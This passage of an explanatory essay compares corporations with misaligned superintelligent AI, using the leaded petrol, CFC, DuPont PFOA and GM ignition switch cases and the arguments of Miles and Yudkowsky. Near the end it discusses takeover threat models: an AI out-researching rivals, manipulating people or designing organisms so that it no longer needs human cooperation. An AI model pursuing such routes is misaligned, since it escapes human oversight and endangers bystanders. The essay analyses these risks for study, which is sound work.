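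Kuipers, who reviewed the American cases in 2012, concludes that the law leaves directors much more freedom than these rulings suggest. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts presume that directors acted in the company's best interests, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. In the *Unocal* case of 1985, about a hostile takeover, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a board to consider the effects on customers, employees and the community. The same court narrowed this freedom a year later in the *Revlon* case. Once the sale of a company is inevitable, its board has to get the highest price for the shareholders. A company is therefore most like a machine with a single objective when it is about to be sold. (British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but the Companies Act 2006 tells them to have regard to employees, the community and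 the environment as they do so.)

American directors still have to justify such concerns by their long-term value to shareholders. Kuipers suggests that a company with a lot of farmland or coastal property could defend large investments in fighting climate change on that ground. But this justification covers only the harm that eventually costs the company money. If the neighbours' anger would cost the paint company $6 a barrel in lost sales, dumping would still save it $4, whereas at $15 a barrel the board could justify treating the waste purely as good business. Long-term profit is a better proxy than this year's profit, but it can still leave out most of the $50.

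Managers also have interests of their own. Stross acknowledged this, saying that companies, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several agendas, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. Suppose the paint company will have to pay $30 a barrel to clean up the river in ten years. Dumping would harm its shareholders as well as its neighbours, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, and who expects to leave in three years, would still gain from it. The shareholders chose the bonus as a proxy for what they wanted, so they have the same problem with their manager as the public has with the company.

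People disagree about how far managers divert companies to their own ends. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that made the comparison with AI before Stross did (the title's abbreviation stands for "unfriendly AI"), argues that employees don't simply pass their goals on to a company. If they did, an Apple employee named Joe who wanted more money would get Apple to make money for him, whereas Apple tries to make money for itself. One reader replied that making money for Apple is just a roundabout way of making money for its shareholders. According to another comment, some people see the pay of American executives as evidence that managers have redirected their companies.

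A third reason to doubt that companies maximise profit is that nobody can compare every option. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people usually *satisfice*, which means they settle for something good enough. Building on his work, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* describes large institutions as ways for people with limited minds to cope with a complex world. If the managers of the paint company are content with $15 a batch and already earn $20 while treating the waste, they may never work out what dumping it would save. Their limited search protects the river for much the same reason that a quantiliser is safer than a perfect optimiser. The protection weakens when a competitor cuts its prices and the managers have to look for savings.

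"Profit maximiser" is thus a fair approximation for a company under heavy competition or about to be sold, but a poor one for a company with a secure market and a founder who cannot be voted out. However, the externality doesn't depend on strict maximisation. A manager may want a bonus, a good reputation in the industry and a quiet life, and protecting the river may not serve any of these goals. Stross and Russell need only the weaker claim that companies usually give too little weight to people outside the transaction, and none of the three doubts undermines it.

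### Three conclusions people draw

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, says people who accept the comparison draw one of three conclusions, mostly depending on their politics. Some conclude that corporations threaten human values as a misaligned superintelligence would, and should be controlled much more tightly or even abolished. Others argue that corporations helped make people much richer with fairly small side effects, so AI should turn out well too. The third group thinks society has controlled corporations well enough to benefit from them, and that people might learn from this how to control AI.

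The blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* comes close to the first conclusion. It suggests that the pursuit of profit was good for people for a long time, because the best way to make money was to invent better products, until companies became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. The three-goods example follows the same pattern. But the post does not measure when companies passed that point, and it describes its ideas as "hastily thrown together". Kuipers considers a future in which corporations keep people in subjection, as people keep chickens and dairy cows, though he thinks it is avoidable.

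Even if corporations are dangerous, AI could be dangerous too. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this objection to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He compares Chiang's argument to saying that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build one. The two dangers can also reinforce each other. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* argues that an AI model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would resist attempts to unplug it.

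One critic in the discussion of *The UFAI among us* found it amusing that people who call corporations superintelligences rarely say the same of governments or religions. This criticism doesn't apply to Farrell and Shalizi, who include democracy among the systems they call monsters.

An essay on the website Edge, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, reaches the second conclusion. It calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage, but also says they are a great force for good and mostly obey the law. It predicts that boards will hand more and more decisions to computers. It argues that the first superintelligent machines will need a lot of expensive electricity, so they will have to earn money by giving customers what they want. The essay describes a superintelligent government as a much greater worry, because governments write their own laws.

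This optimism depends on the machines needing human customers, and the companies in the production web eventually stop needing them. The essay itself says only that the machines will have a motive to serve people "at least for a while". The good record of corporations is also partly due to the laws they had to obey. Stross, for example, credits regulation with much of the improvement in car safety since the 1930s. So the record can't show how well corporations would have behaved if nobody had been able to enforce those laws.

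Miles pursues the third conclusion. The paint factory shows why it is attractive, because a tax changed what the company did without changing its values or design, and the government didn't need to know how to make paint. John Thornhill, who wrote the Financial Times column about Russell, draws a similar parallel between carbon taxes and AI programs that take account of more of what society wants. But the tax worked because the government knew about the waste, could count the barrels and could make the company pay. A superintelligent system might produce kinds of waste that no inspector had heard of. Kuipers would prefer companies to treat people as neighbours whose interests matter in themselves, so that the companies would behave well even where no law or inspector could reach them. That is much closer to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and it is harder to achieve with a tax.

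## What corporate harms show about ignorance and indifference

In the paint factory example, the managers know exactly what each dumped barrel does to the river. In real cases, people can argue for decades over who in a company knew what. Whether harm comes from ignorance or indifference matters for AI because greater intelligence can correct a system's ignorance but doesn't make it care about the harm it causes.

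### CFCs and leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), played a leading role in developing two products that harmed people worldwide. In 1921 he and his colleagues discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. In 1928 his team developed *CFCs*, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, as refrigerants.

Refrigerators then used gases such as methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a household. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, as Midgley showed the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. They are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The chemist James Lovelock found a CFC in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and he and his co-authors wrote in *Nature* that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

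In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the hazard in the same journal. CFCs slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of each cycle, so it can repeat the process perhaps 100,000 times. No test a refrigerator company might have run in 1928 would have revealed this.

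After 1974, manufacturers could say they doubted that CFCs were harmful, but not that they were unaware of the possibility. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed harm, and opposed restrictions in the meantime. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out. By then it was developing substitutes to sell, and the treaty restricted its competitors too. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

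Lead, on the other hand, was widely known to be poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol. In 1922, officials of the US Public Health Service asked whether lead from car exhausts might endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously but had done no experiments. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning.

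The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. After only several months of study, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal slower damage and asked for more research. The lead industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

The United States finally phased out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from 1975 to clean up other exhaust gases. Regulators also tightened the limits on lead itself and banned it in petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

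### Whether polluting paid DuPont

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Between 1951 and 2013 it released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company's managers knew and what they stood to gain.

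By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical builds up in the body and does not break down in the environment. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the public authorities or the plant's neighbours.

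In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. The heads of the company's business units met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, continuing with equipment to reduce the pollution, and continuing without the equipment. The medical and legal departments favoured giving up PFOA. The executives chose to continue without the equipment, and production more than doubled.

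An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value that expense at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They put the cost of the pollution to society at $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby. The incinerator was clearly worth building for society, but a company that cares only about its shareholders compares its cost with the penalties it expects. Polluting pays if

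cost of the incinerator > chance of being caught × penalty.

DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, most of it in 2005 and 2017. A tally in 1984 would have put these penalties much lower, because a company can invest money it doesn't owe for decades. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the 2017 settlement of about $671 million was worth about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together about $100 million. Polluting was therefore more profitable if the chance of being caught was below about 19%. If DuPont had faced the full $1.1 billion immediately, a 2% chance of being caught would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

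Shapira and Zingales cannot show what chance of being caught the executives had in mind, but they think it was below 19%. Chemical companies were hiding a great deal at the time. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, they submitted 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Shapira and Zingales also argue that the events that exposed DuPont were unlikely. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case of a farming family whose cattle had died. This second argument is weaker, because DuPont might have been exposed in many other ways, and any particular one would look unlikely in retrospect.

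The documents don't show executives deciding to make people ill. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important evidence. But DuPont knew enough to protect its workers. It set strict exposure limits for staff and checked them, while the memo contains no discussion of a safe level for the neighbours. Workers were probably exposed to more PFOA, which explains some of the difference, but it doesn't explain why the company chose not to study the risk to everyone else.

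The farming family's lawsuit led to a class action, whose 2004 settlement paid for an independent study of the community's health. In 2012 the scientists who ran the study linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont stopped using the chemical by 2013. By the time the story became public, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or otherwise escaped blame.

### The General Motors ignition switch

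In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, even the vibration of other keys on the ring could switch off a moving car. When this happened, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags stopped working. GM recalled the first cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

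GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety problem. They also did not realise that turning the key to "Accessory" disabled the airbags. Committees therefore treated the fault as merely a nuisance when they discussed whether a repair was worth the money.

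They predicted the stalls but did not recognise that stalling was dangerous, and they did not predict that the airbags would fail to inflate.

Other people connected the two facts years earlier. A Wisconsin state trooper suspected the switch after a fatal crash in 2006, and researchers at Indiana University named it as one of two possible causes. Their study was on GM's servers, but according to The Truth About Cars' *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (2014), the company did not see it until 2014. The US car safety regulator admitted in a review that it also had the trooper's theory and failed to follow it up, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

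In 2006 one engineer approved a stiffer switch without changing the part number, so investigators could not understand why newer cars had far fewer such accidents. He later told them he had never changed the switch. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a handful of engineers in other departments had received emails about the new part but apparently did not grasp what the emails meant. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference.

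GM and its critics dispute how innocent this ignorance was. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the investigation had found no cover-up and no evidence that employees traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out documents showing that top managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. CBS News reports that GM avoided the word "stall" in a bulletin to dealers because it was a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem. Whoever chose the wording presumably had some idea that stalling could be dangerous.

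Ignorance also explains less of the delay in its later years. By 2011, GM staff knew that the airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be responsible, and an outside lawyer had warned of punitive damages. After the expert's discovery, GM still took ten months to begin the recall. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had concealed the defect from the regulator.

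### Adding up what employees know

American courts apply the *collective knowledge doctrine* when knowledge is scattered among a company's employees. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than that amount, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals.

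The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals judges upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and should not escape responsibility by doing so.

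A conviction required wilfulness as well as knowledge. The jury could find wilfulness either in an employee's actions or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence that a head teller knew a report was due and once decided not to file it because the man was "a good customer". *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) concludes that the court may not have needed the doctrine. It says that judges have sometimes added up employees' knowledge, but have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intention. US Justice Department officials said in 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual.

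The doctrine can be unfair. Suppose an accountant files a client's tax return without knowing that a figure is false, while the one colleague who knows is out sick. Under the doctrine, the firm "knows" the return is false, although nobody has done anything wrong. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, proposes asking instead whether the company's procedures could gather and combine the information the law requires. By that test, a firm with sound checks that failed once would fare much better than one that had never built any.

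A court can decide that a company knew something, but that does not put the knowledge in front of the people making decisions. If a thousand employees each know one fact, there are 499,500 pairs of facts, and perhaps only one pair reveals a danger. At GM, the two facts were that the key slipped to "Accessory" and that the airbags did not work in that position. Somebody needed a reason to look for a connection between them. Storing both facts in one place would not have been enough, since the university's study was already on the servers.

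The same could happen in an AI system made of many agents. One agent might hold the city's list of lead pipes and another might know what acidic water does to lead, while a third chooses the river. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, recommend the collective knowledge doctrine as a precedent for governing AI, with people remaining responsible for what agents do. Such a rule would give the city's contractor a reason to connect the agents, but it could also give the contractor a reason to record less. GM employees were wary of putting safety concerns on paper, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, and a DuPont lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving written evidence about PFOA.

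### The four kinds of harm in these cases

A single product can cause different kinds of harm at different times.

| Case | Period | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1928 to 1974 | Unforeseeable |
| CFCs | 1974 to 1988 | Accepted, with real doubt about its size |
| Leaded petrol | From 1922 | Accepted, with real doubt at first |
| PFOA in drinking water | From 1984 | Accepted |
| Ignition switch | 2004 to about 2011 | Overlooked |
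| Ignition switch | About 2011 to 2014 | Increasingly accepted |

None of the companies sought the harm, since they gained nothing from anyone's illness or death. Most of the accepted harm was reckless as the *Model Penal Code* defines the term, because managers knew of a serious risk but were not certain of the result. In several cases they could have reduced the uncertainty but had little reason to, so their ignorance was partly a product of indifference. Midgley had done no experiments on exhaust fumes, and DuPont chose not to study its neighbours.

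Four famous cases cannot show how common each kind of harm is. Lawsuits expose internal documents, and proof that a company knew about a harm makes a better story than proof that it didn't. Famous cases also rarely include companies that quietly dropped a dangerous product, and they leave out companies that successfully hid the harm.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a carmaker's staff raise 1,000 concerns, and only ten turn out to involve deadly defects. Anyone who studies the resulting disasters will find ten correct warnings that managers ignored, but not the 990 false alarms that looked much the same at the time.

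The cases also leave out benefits. CFCs replaced refrigerants that killed people in their homes. Shapira and Zingales value DuPont's profits from using PFOA at about $1.1 billion, roughly three times their deliberately low estimate of the social cost. The strongest criticism of DuPont is therefore that it refused to buy the incinerator, which would have prevented much of the harm while allowing the company to keep the profits.

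### Damage across whole industries

Measuring every industry is one way to avoid selecting only famous cases. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) did this for air pollution. It used a computer model to estimate the damage one extra ton of a pollutant would do from each of about 10,000 sources, mostly by shortening people's lives. Multiplying these estimates by the tons each source emitted in 2002 gave $184 billion of damage for the whole market economy.

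They then compared each industry's damage with its *value added*, the value of what it sells minus what it pays other businesses for materials and services. The damage was clearly larger in seven of about 820 industries.

| Industry | Damage ÷ value added | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 6.7 | 2.3 to 16.8 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 | 1.8 to 13.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | 1.6 to 12.1 |
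| Coal-fired power | 2.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Marinas | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.8 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 | 0.5 to 3.3 |

The ranges come from varying the assumptions about the value of a life, whether that value depends on age, and how deadly fine particles are. Only the first three industries do more damage than their value added under every assumption. Coal-fired power does the most total damage, at $53 billion a year, not counting its effect on the climate.

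A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the country would be better off without the industry. Value added leaves out what electricity is worth to customers beyond its price, and fees probably understate the benefit of treating sewage, which public bodies often do instead of companies. Muller and colleagues estimate that efficient regulation of sulphur dioxide would cut the damage from coal plants by more than 80% while increasing the cost of controls only slightly. Like DuPont, the industry was therefore saving very little money by causing much of the harm. The plants' owners and regulators had known for decades that the smoke was harmful, so this was mostly accepted harm, and much of it was legal.

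*Fine particulate matter damages and value added in the US economy* (Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller, 2019) later estimated that damage fell by about 20% between 2008 and 2014, and that farms had overtaken power companies as the largest source. A summary from Stanford puts the 2014 damage at $790 billion, or about 5% of GDP. That figure is not comparable with the earlier $184 billion, because such totals depend heavily on how researchers value a death. But Carnegie Mellon University reports that fine-particle pollution rose between 2016 and 2018, causing about 9,700 additional premature deaths.

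### What better foresight would change

A system with more foresight than any company would probably have prevented the worst of GM's ignition switch disaster, if it cared about drivers. It could have compared every pair of facts in GM's files overnight and found the study on the company's servers. It might also have suspected before 1974 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, although somebody would still have had to measure how chlorine reacts with ozone.

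Better foresight would not have made DuPont's executives value their neighbours' health. An indifferent system would also have little reason to investigate a harm, however good its foresight, because information is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change a decision. DuPont had a reason to investigate only to the extent that it might have to pay for the harm.

Foresight could even make indifference more harmful. Suppose a company owns 100 plants like DuPont's, and each has a 30% chance of being caught. If the company can't tell which ones will be caught, it expects to pay $30 million per plant in penalties, so it builds a $18.8 million incinerator at all of them. If it can predict exactly which 30 will be caught, it builds incinerators only there and pollutes at the other 70. (If the chance were 10%, the ignorant company would pollute at all 100 plants and the better-informed one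 at 90, so foresight would help slightly.)

A company that gave some weight to its neighbours' health for their sake would build all 100 incinerators whether or not it could predict the inspections. With $369 million of harm at each plant, it would only need to count the neighbours' losses at six cents on the dollar.

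## How far corporations resemble superintelligent systems

A company can neglect its neighbours while being far less capable than a superintelligence. Corporations could therefore show how a goal-seeking system comes to neglect the consequences of its actions, even if they don't match a superintelligence in ability. Most objections to calling corporations "slow AI" concern their ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the two property by property in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Robert Miles does much the same in the video that describes the three conclusions people draw from the comparison. He considers only companies that don't use AI, since comparing AI with companies that run on AI would be circular.

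### Work that people can divide

Corporations are already superhuman at work that many people can do at once. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. The gain comes partly from numbers and partly from specialisation. A rocket company can assign engines, aerodynamics and electronics to different specialists, and no one person could match each of them in their own field. But Miles points out that specialisation broadens a company's abilities without raising the level of any one of them, so the engines are still only as good as the best engine designers can make them.

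Strategy is much harder to divide among people. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, when computers could not yet beat the best players. The company's strongest player would get little help from the rest of the staff, so the company would lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion, it would play as well as one human.

Adding more people may not make up for a lack of individual scientific insight. According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. The AI researcher Grace (2022) makes the same point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, using an imaginary difficulty scale for mathematics problems. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem, then humanity as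 a whole can't solve one either. The first AI system to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would have surpassed all of human society.

Grace's example assumes that nobody can break a level 10 problem into easier ones, but mathematicians sometimes can. About a hundred of them spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and no individual could have written the whole proof.

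AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experiments in which small groups usually did better than individuals. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study, groups beat individuals at a version of Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These results are only a rough guide to corporations, which have far more people, as well as managers, records and years of practice.

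Some of the limits seem to come from dividing work, whether people or AIs do it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single AI agents with teams of agents that have the same computing budget. Teams whose members coordinated without a leader did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where they could explore in parallel. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step had to fit the ones before. Adding agents also tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A superintelligence made up of many cooperating agents might therefore have some of a company's weaknesses. Unlike a company, it could give a task that doesn't divide well to one very large model.

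### The best of a thousand ideas

A company can also ask many people for a plan and use the best one. Miles built a simple model to see how much this helps. In his model, the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The team always uses its best idea.

| People who suggest an idea | Average score of the best idea | Average score of the chosen idea under less generous assumptions |
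|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 140 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points. Going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only about 15 points, although it takes 900 more people. (Miles gives lower scores, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation near 10 rather than 20. The returns diminish in the same way.)

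In this model, a thousand people still do much better than one person, who would have an idea worth 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. But the best idea from all 8 billion people on Earth would average only about 228. A system whose typical idea scored 230 would do slightly better than that with a single suggestion.

Miles considers the model too generous to companies, for two reasons. It treats people's ideas as independent, whereas colleagues have often had the same training and read the same reports. It also assumes that the team always knows which idea is best. The last column of the table relaxes both assumptions. Half of the variation in quality is common to everyone, so adding people doesn't improve that part, and whoever chooses the best idea typically misjudges each one by about 20 points. A thousand people then score 126 on average, the same as six or seven people under the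 original assumptions.

In other ways, the model underestimates companies. It assumes that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, on which extremely good ideas are extremely rare. If quality instead followed a lopsided curve, on which an idea ten times as good is a hundred times as rare, a hundred times as many people would produce a best idea about ten times as good. Inventions and business ideas may well follow such a curve, since a few of them earn most of the money. The model also covers only one round of suggestions. In practice, people improve on one another's ideas, which is how humanity got from stone tools to rockets.

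A corporation's need to recognise good ideas is a harder limit to overcome. Miles observes that judging a plan is often, but not always, easier than thinking of one. Anyone can see that a rocket is badly designed when it explodes, but seeing the flaw in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a good rocket.

### Chess crowds and move 37

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky and Miles both cite the game as a sign that pooling people's judgement doesn't raise it far above the best individual's.

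The game was much closer than the result suggests. The crowd had four official advisers, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised the suggestions and objections from the discussion board. On the tenth move, the crowd followed her into a position that no recorded game had reached. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he had never put as much effort into any other game. He also read the discussion board during the game.

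After 50 moves, perfect play by both sides would still have led to a draw. On the 54th move, the crowd followed Krush's advice into a losing position, failing to recognise that a move recommended by another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, would have saved the game.

A larger crowd did better in 2025, when about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). 35% of the voters chose a fifth move that would have given away a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). After a slightly inaccurate opening, Carlsen said, "they didn't give me a single chance". The crowd had five coaches, including a grandmaster. A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of about 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed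 up to tie the world’s top chess player*).

Pooling their judgement and listening to good advisers made the voters in these games much stronger, since hardly any of them could have held Carlsen to a draw alone. But it only raised them to about the level of the best human players.

In Go, a machine has found a winning move that human experts would probably not have played. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win. The program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, said on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would ever have chosen it.

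Miles argues that a company playing Go would never make such a move. If 10,000 players each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of suggesting it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it because, based on everything they knew about Go, it looked bad. A company's strategy is therefore limited by what its decision-makers can recognise as good.

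That limit applies to committees more than to people in general. Two games later, Lee won with a 78th move that was just as unlikely, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. He didn't have to persuade anyone before playing it. A company run by a stubborn founder can sometimes act on a brilliant idea that a board would have rejected, but it can act on a terrible one just as easily.

### Speed

A company can have high *throughput*, the amount of work it finishes in a given time, and still have high *latency*, the time it takes to finish any one piece. Miles compares a company to a computer disk sent by post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive.

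Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, and 100 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in order. Nine people could split the other 900 days of work and finish the project in 200 days. Nine hundred people would need 101 days, and hiring more could not bring the total below 100. A system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could finish the whole project by itself in one day, if it didn't have to wait for anything in the physical world, such as an experiment.

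Miles thinks companies are controllable in large part because they are slow, which sometimes gives even governments time to react. But the margin is small. DuPont's executives decided in 1984 to keep polluting, and the company stopped using PFOA only by 2013. A superintelligence could combine a large company's throughput with much lower latency than any human, and nobody has ever had to supervise something like that.

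### Coherence and human staff

Yudkowsky also doubts that companies pursue any goal consistently. Mathematicians have proved *coherence theorems*, which say that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising its expected score on a single objective. Neither people nor companies meet the conditions. An executive may turn down a profitable but illegal deal for fear of prison, and a comfortable management may ignore a competitor out of laziness. (In the survey that ranked organisations, the ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, though the raters disagreed widely.)

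One way to measure the gap is *instrumental efficiency*. A system is instrumentally efficient, relative to a group of people, if they can never find a better way to reach its goal than the one it chose. A comment on AI Impacts' article gives the example of a modern chess program. When it makes a strange move, even a grandmaster should assume the move is good. Nobody has reason to trust a company that much, since its share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or gives up a mistake that many investors had noticed years before.

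A reply to the comment points out that efficiency is relative, so a company may be inefficient compared with the whole stock market and still outwit the people who try to restrain it. DuPont, for example, kept its neighbours ignorant for two decades without needing a perfect strategy.

Companies are also made of people who have their own reasons to refuse harmful plans. Yudkowsky accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders. But their directors and employees would object to a plan to turn them into paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has no such employees, and it would have no reason to stop when its own shareholders were in danger.

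This protection covers some people much better than others. DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA but told the neighbours nothing. Employees can be relied on to resist a harm that would reach them and their families, but when a harm falls on strangers, the public depends on employees who are willing to risk their jobs.

### Self-improvement and copying

Companies improve themselves. *SRG 4*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists ways for networks of people to become more capable, including better communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy. The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* treats existing organisations as intelligent systems with their own preferences and a lot of power to act on them.

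Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that organisations show little interest in improving how they think. One cheap way to do so is an *internal prediction market*, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by June, and the odds show what they really expect. Very few companies have one, possibly because the odds would embarrass overconfident managers. More fundamentally, most of a company's thinking happens in human brains, which the company can't redesign. It can train an engineer or buy her a better computer, but it can't double her memory. An AI system might be able to change how it learns and reasons, then use the improved methods to look for the next change.

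Copying may matter even more. A company that wants a second person as good as its best engineer has to find one, hire her and spend months teaching her what the first one knows. According to *SRG 4*, transferring that knowledge directly would probably be infeasible even with wires between brains, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. By contrast, according to *Superintelligence 5*, people could duplicate digital minds as often as they liked, some of them could share memories, and the copies could have closely matching goals.

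A thousand copies of one AI system would lose much less time to meetings and office politics than a thousand employees do. They would also be worse at catching one another's mistakes, because they would tend to make the same ones. In Miles's model, choosing the best idea would help very little if the copies all had nearly the same one. A superintelligence made of copies would gain most on work that needs many workers who agree on the goal.

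### Rivals of equal strength

Every company has to deal with competitors of its own size, larger alliances of companies, governments, customers and suppliers, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Managers also face much of this pressure personally. For example, if a company would gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, the employees who arranged it would risk life in prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders.

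Yudkowsky describes how an AI system could escape such pressure. Suppose its developers are two months ahead of the next laboratory, and the system becomes able to do its own research a thousand times as fast as people. In those two months, it could do work that would take a human researcher 167 years. If it used that time to design its own biological organisms, or to become extremely good at manipulating people, it might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

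This is the most speculative of the differences. A company staffed by humans can't think a thousand times as fast as its rivals, but an AI system might not be able to either. Experiments take time however fast a system thinks, and the laboratory in second place would also be using AI. If many systems improve together, each will face rivals of roughly equal strength, as companies do now. However, people might not be among those rivals, and might instead be harmed as bystanders, like the neighbours of the chemical plant.

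### Whether the argument for catastrophe proves too much

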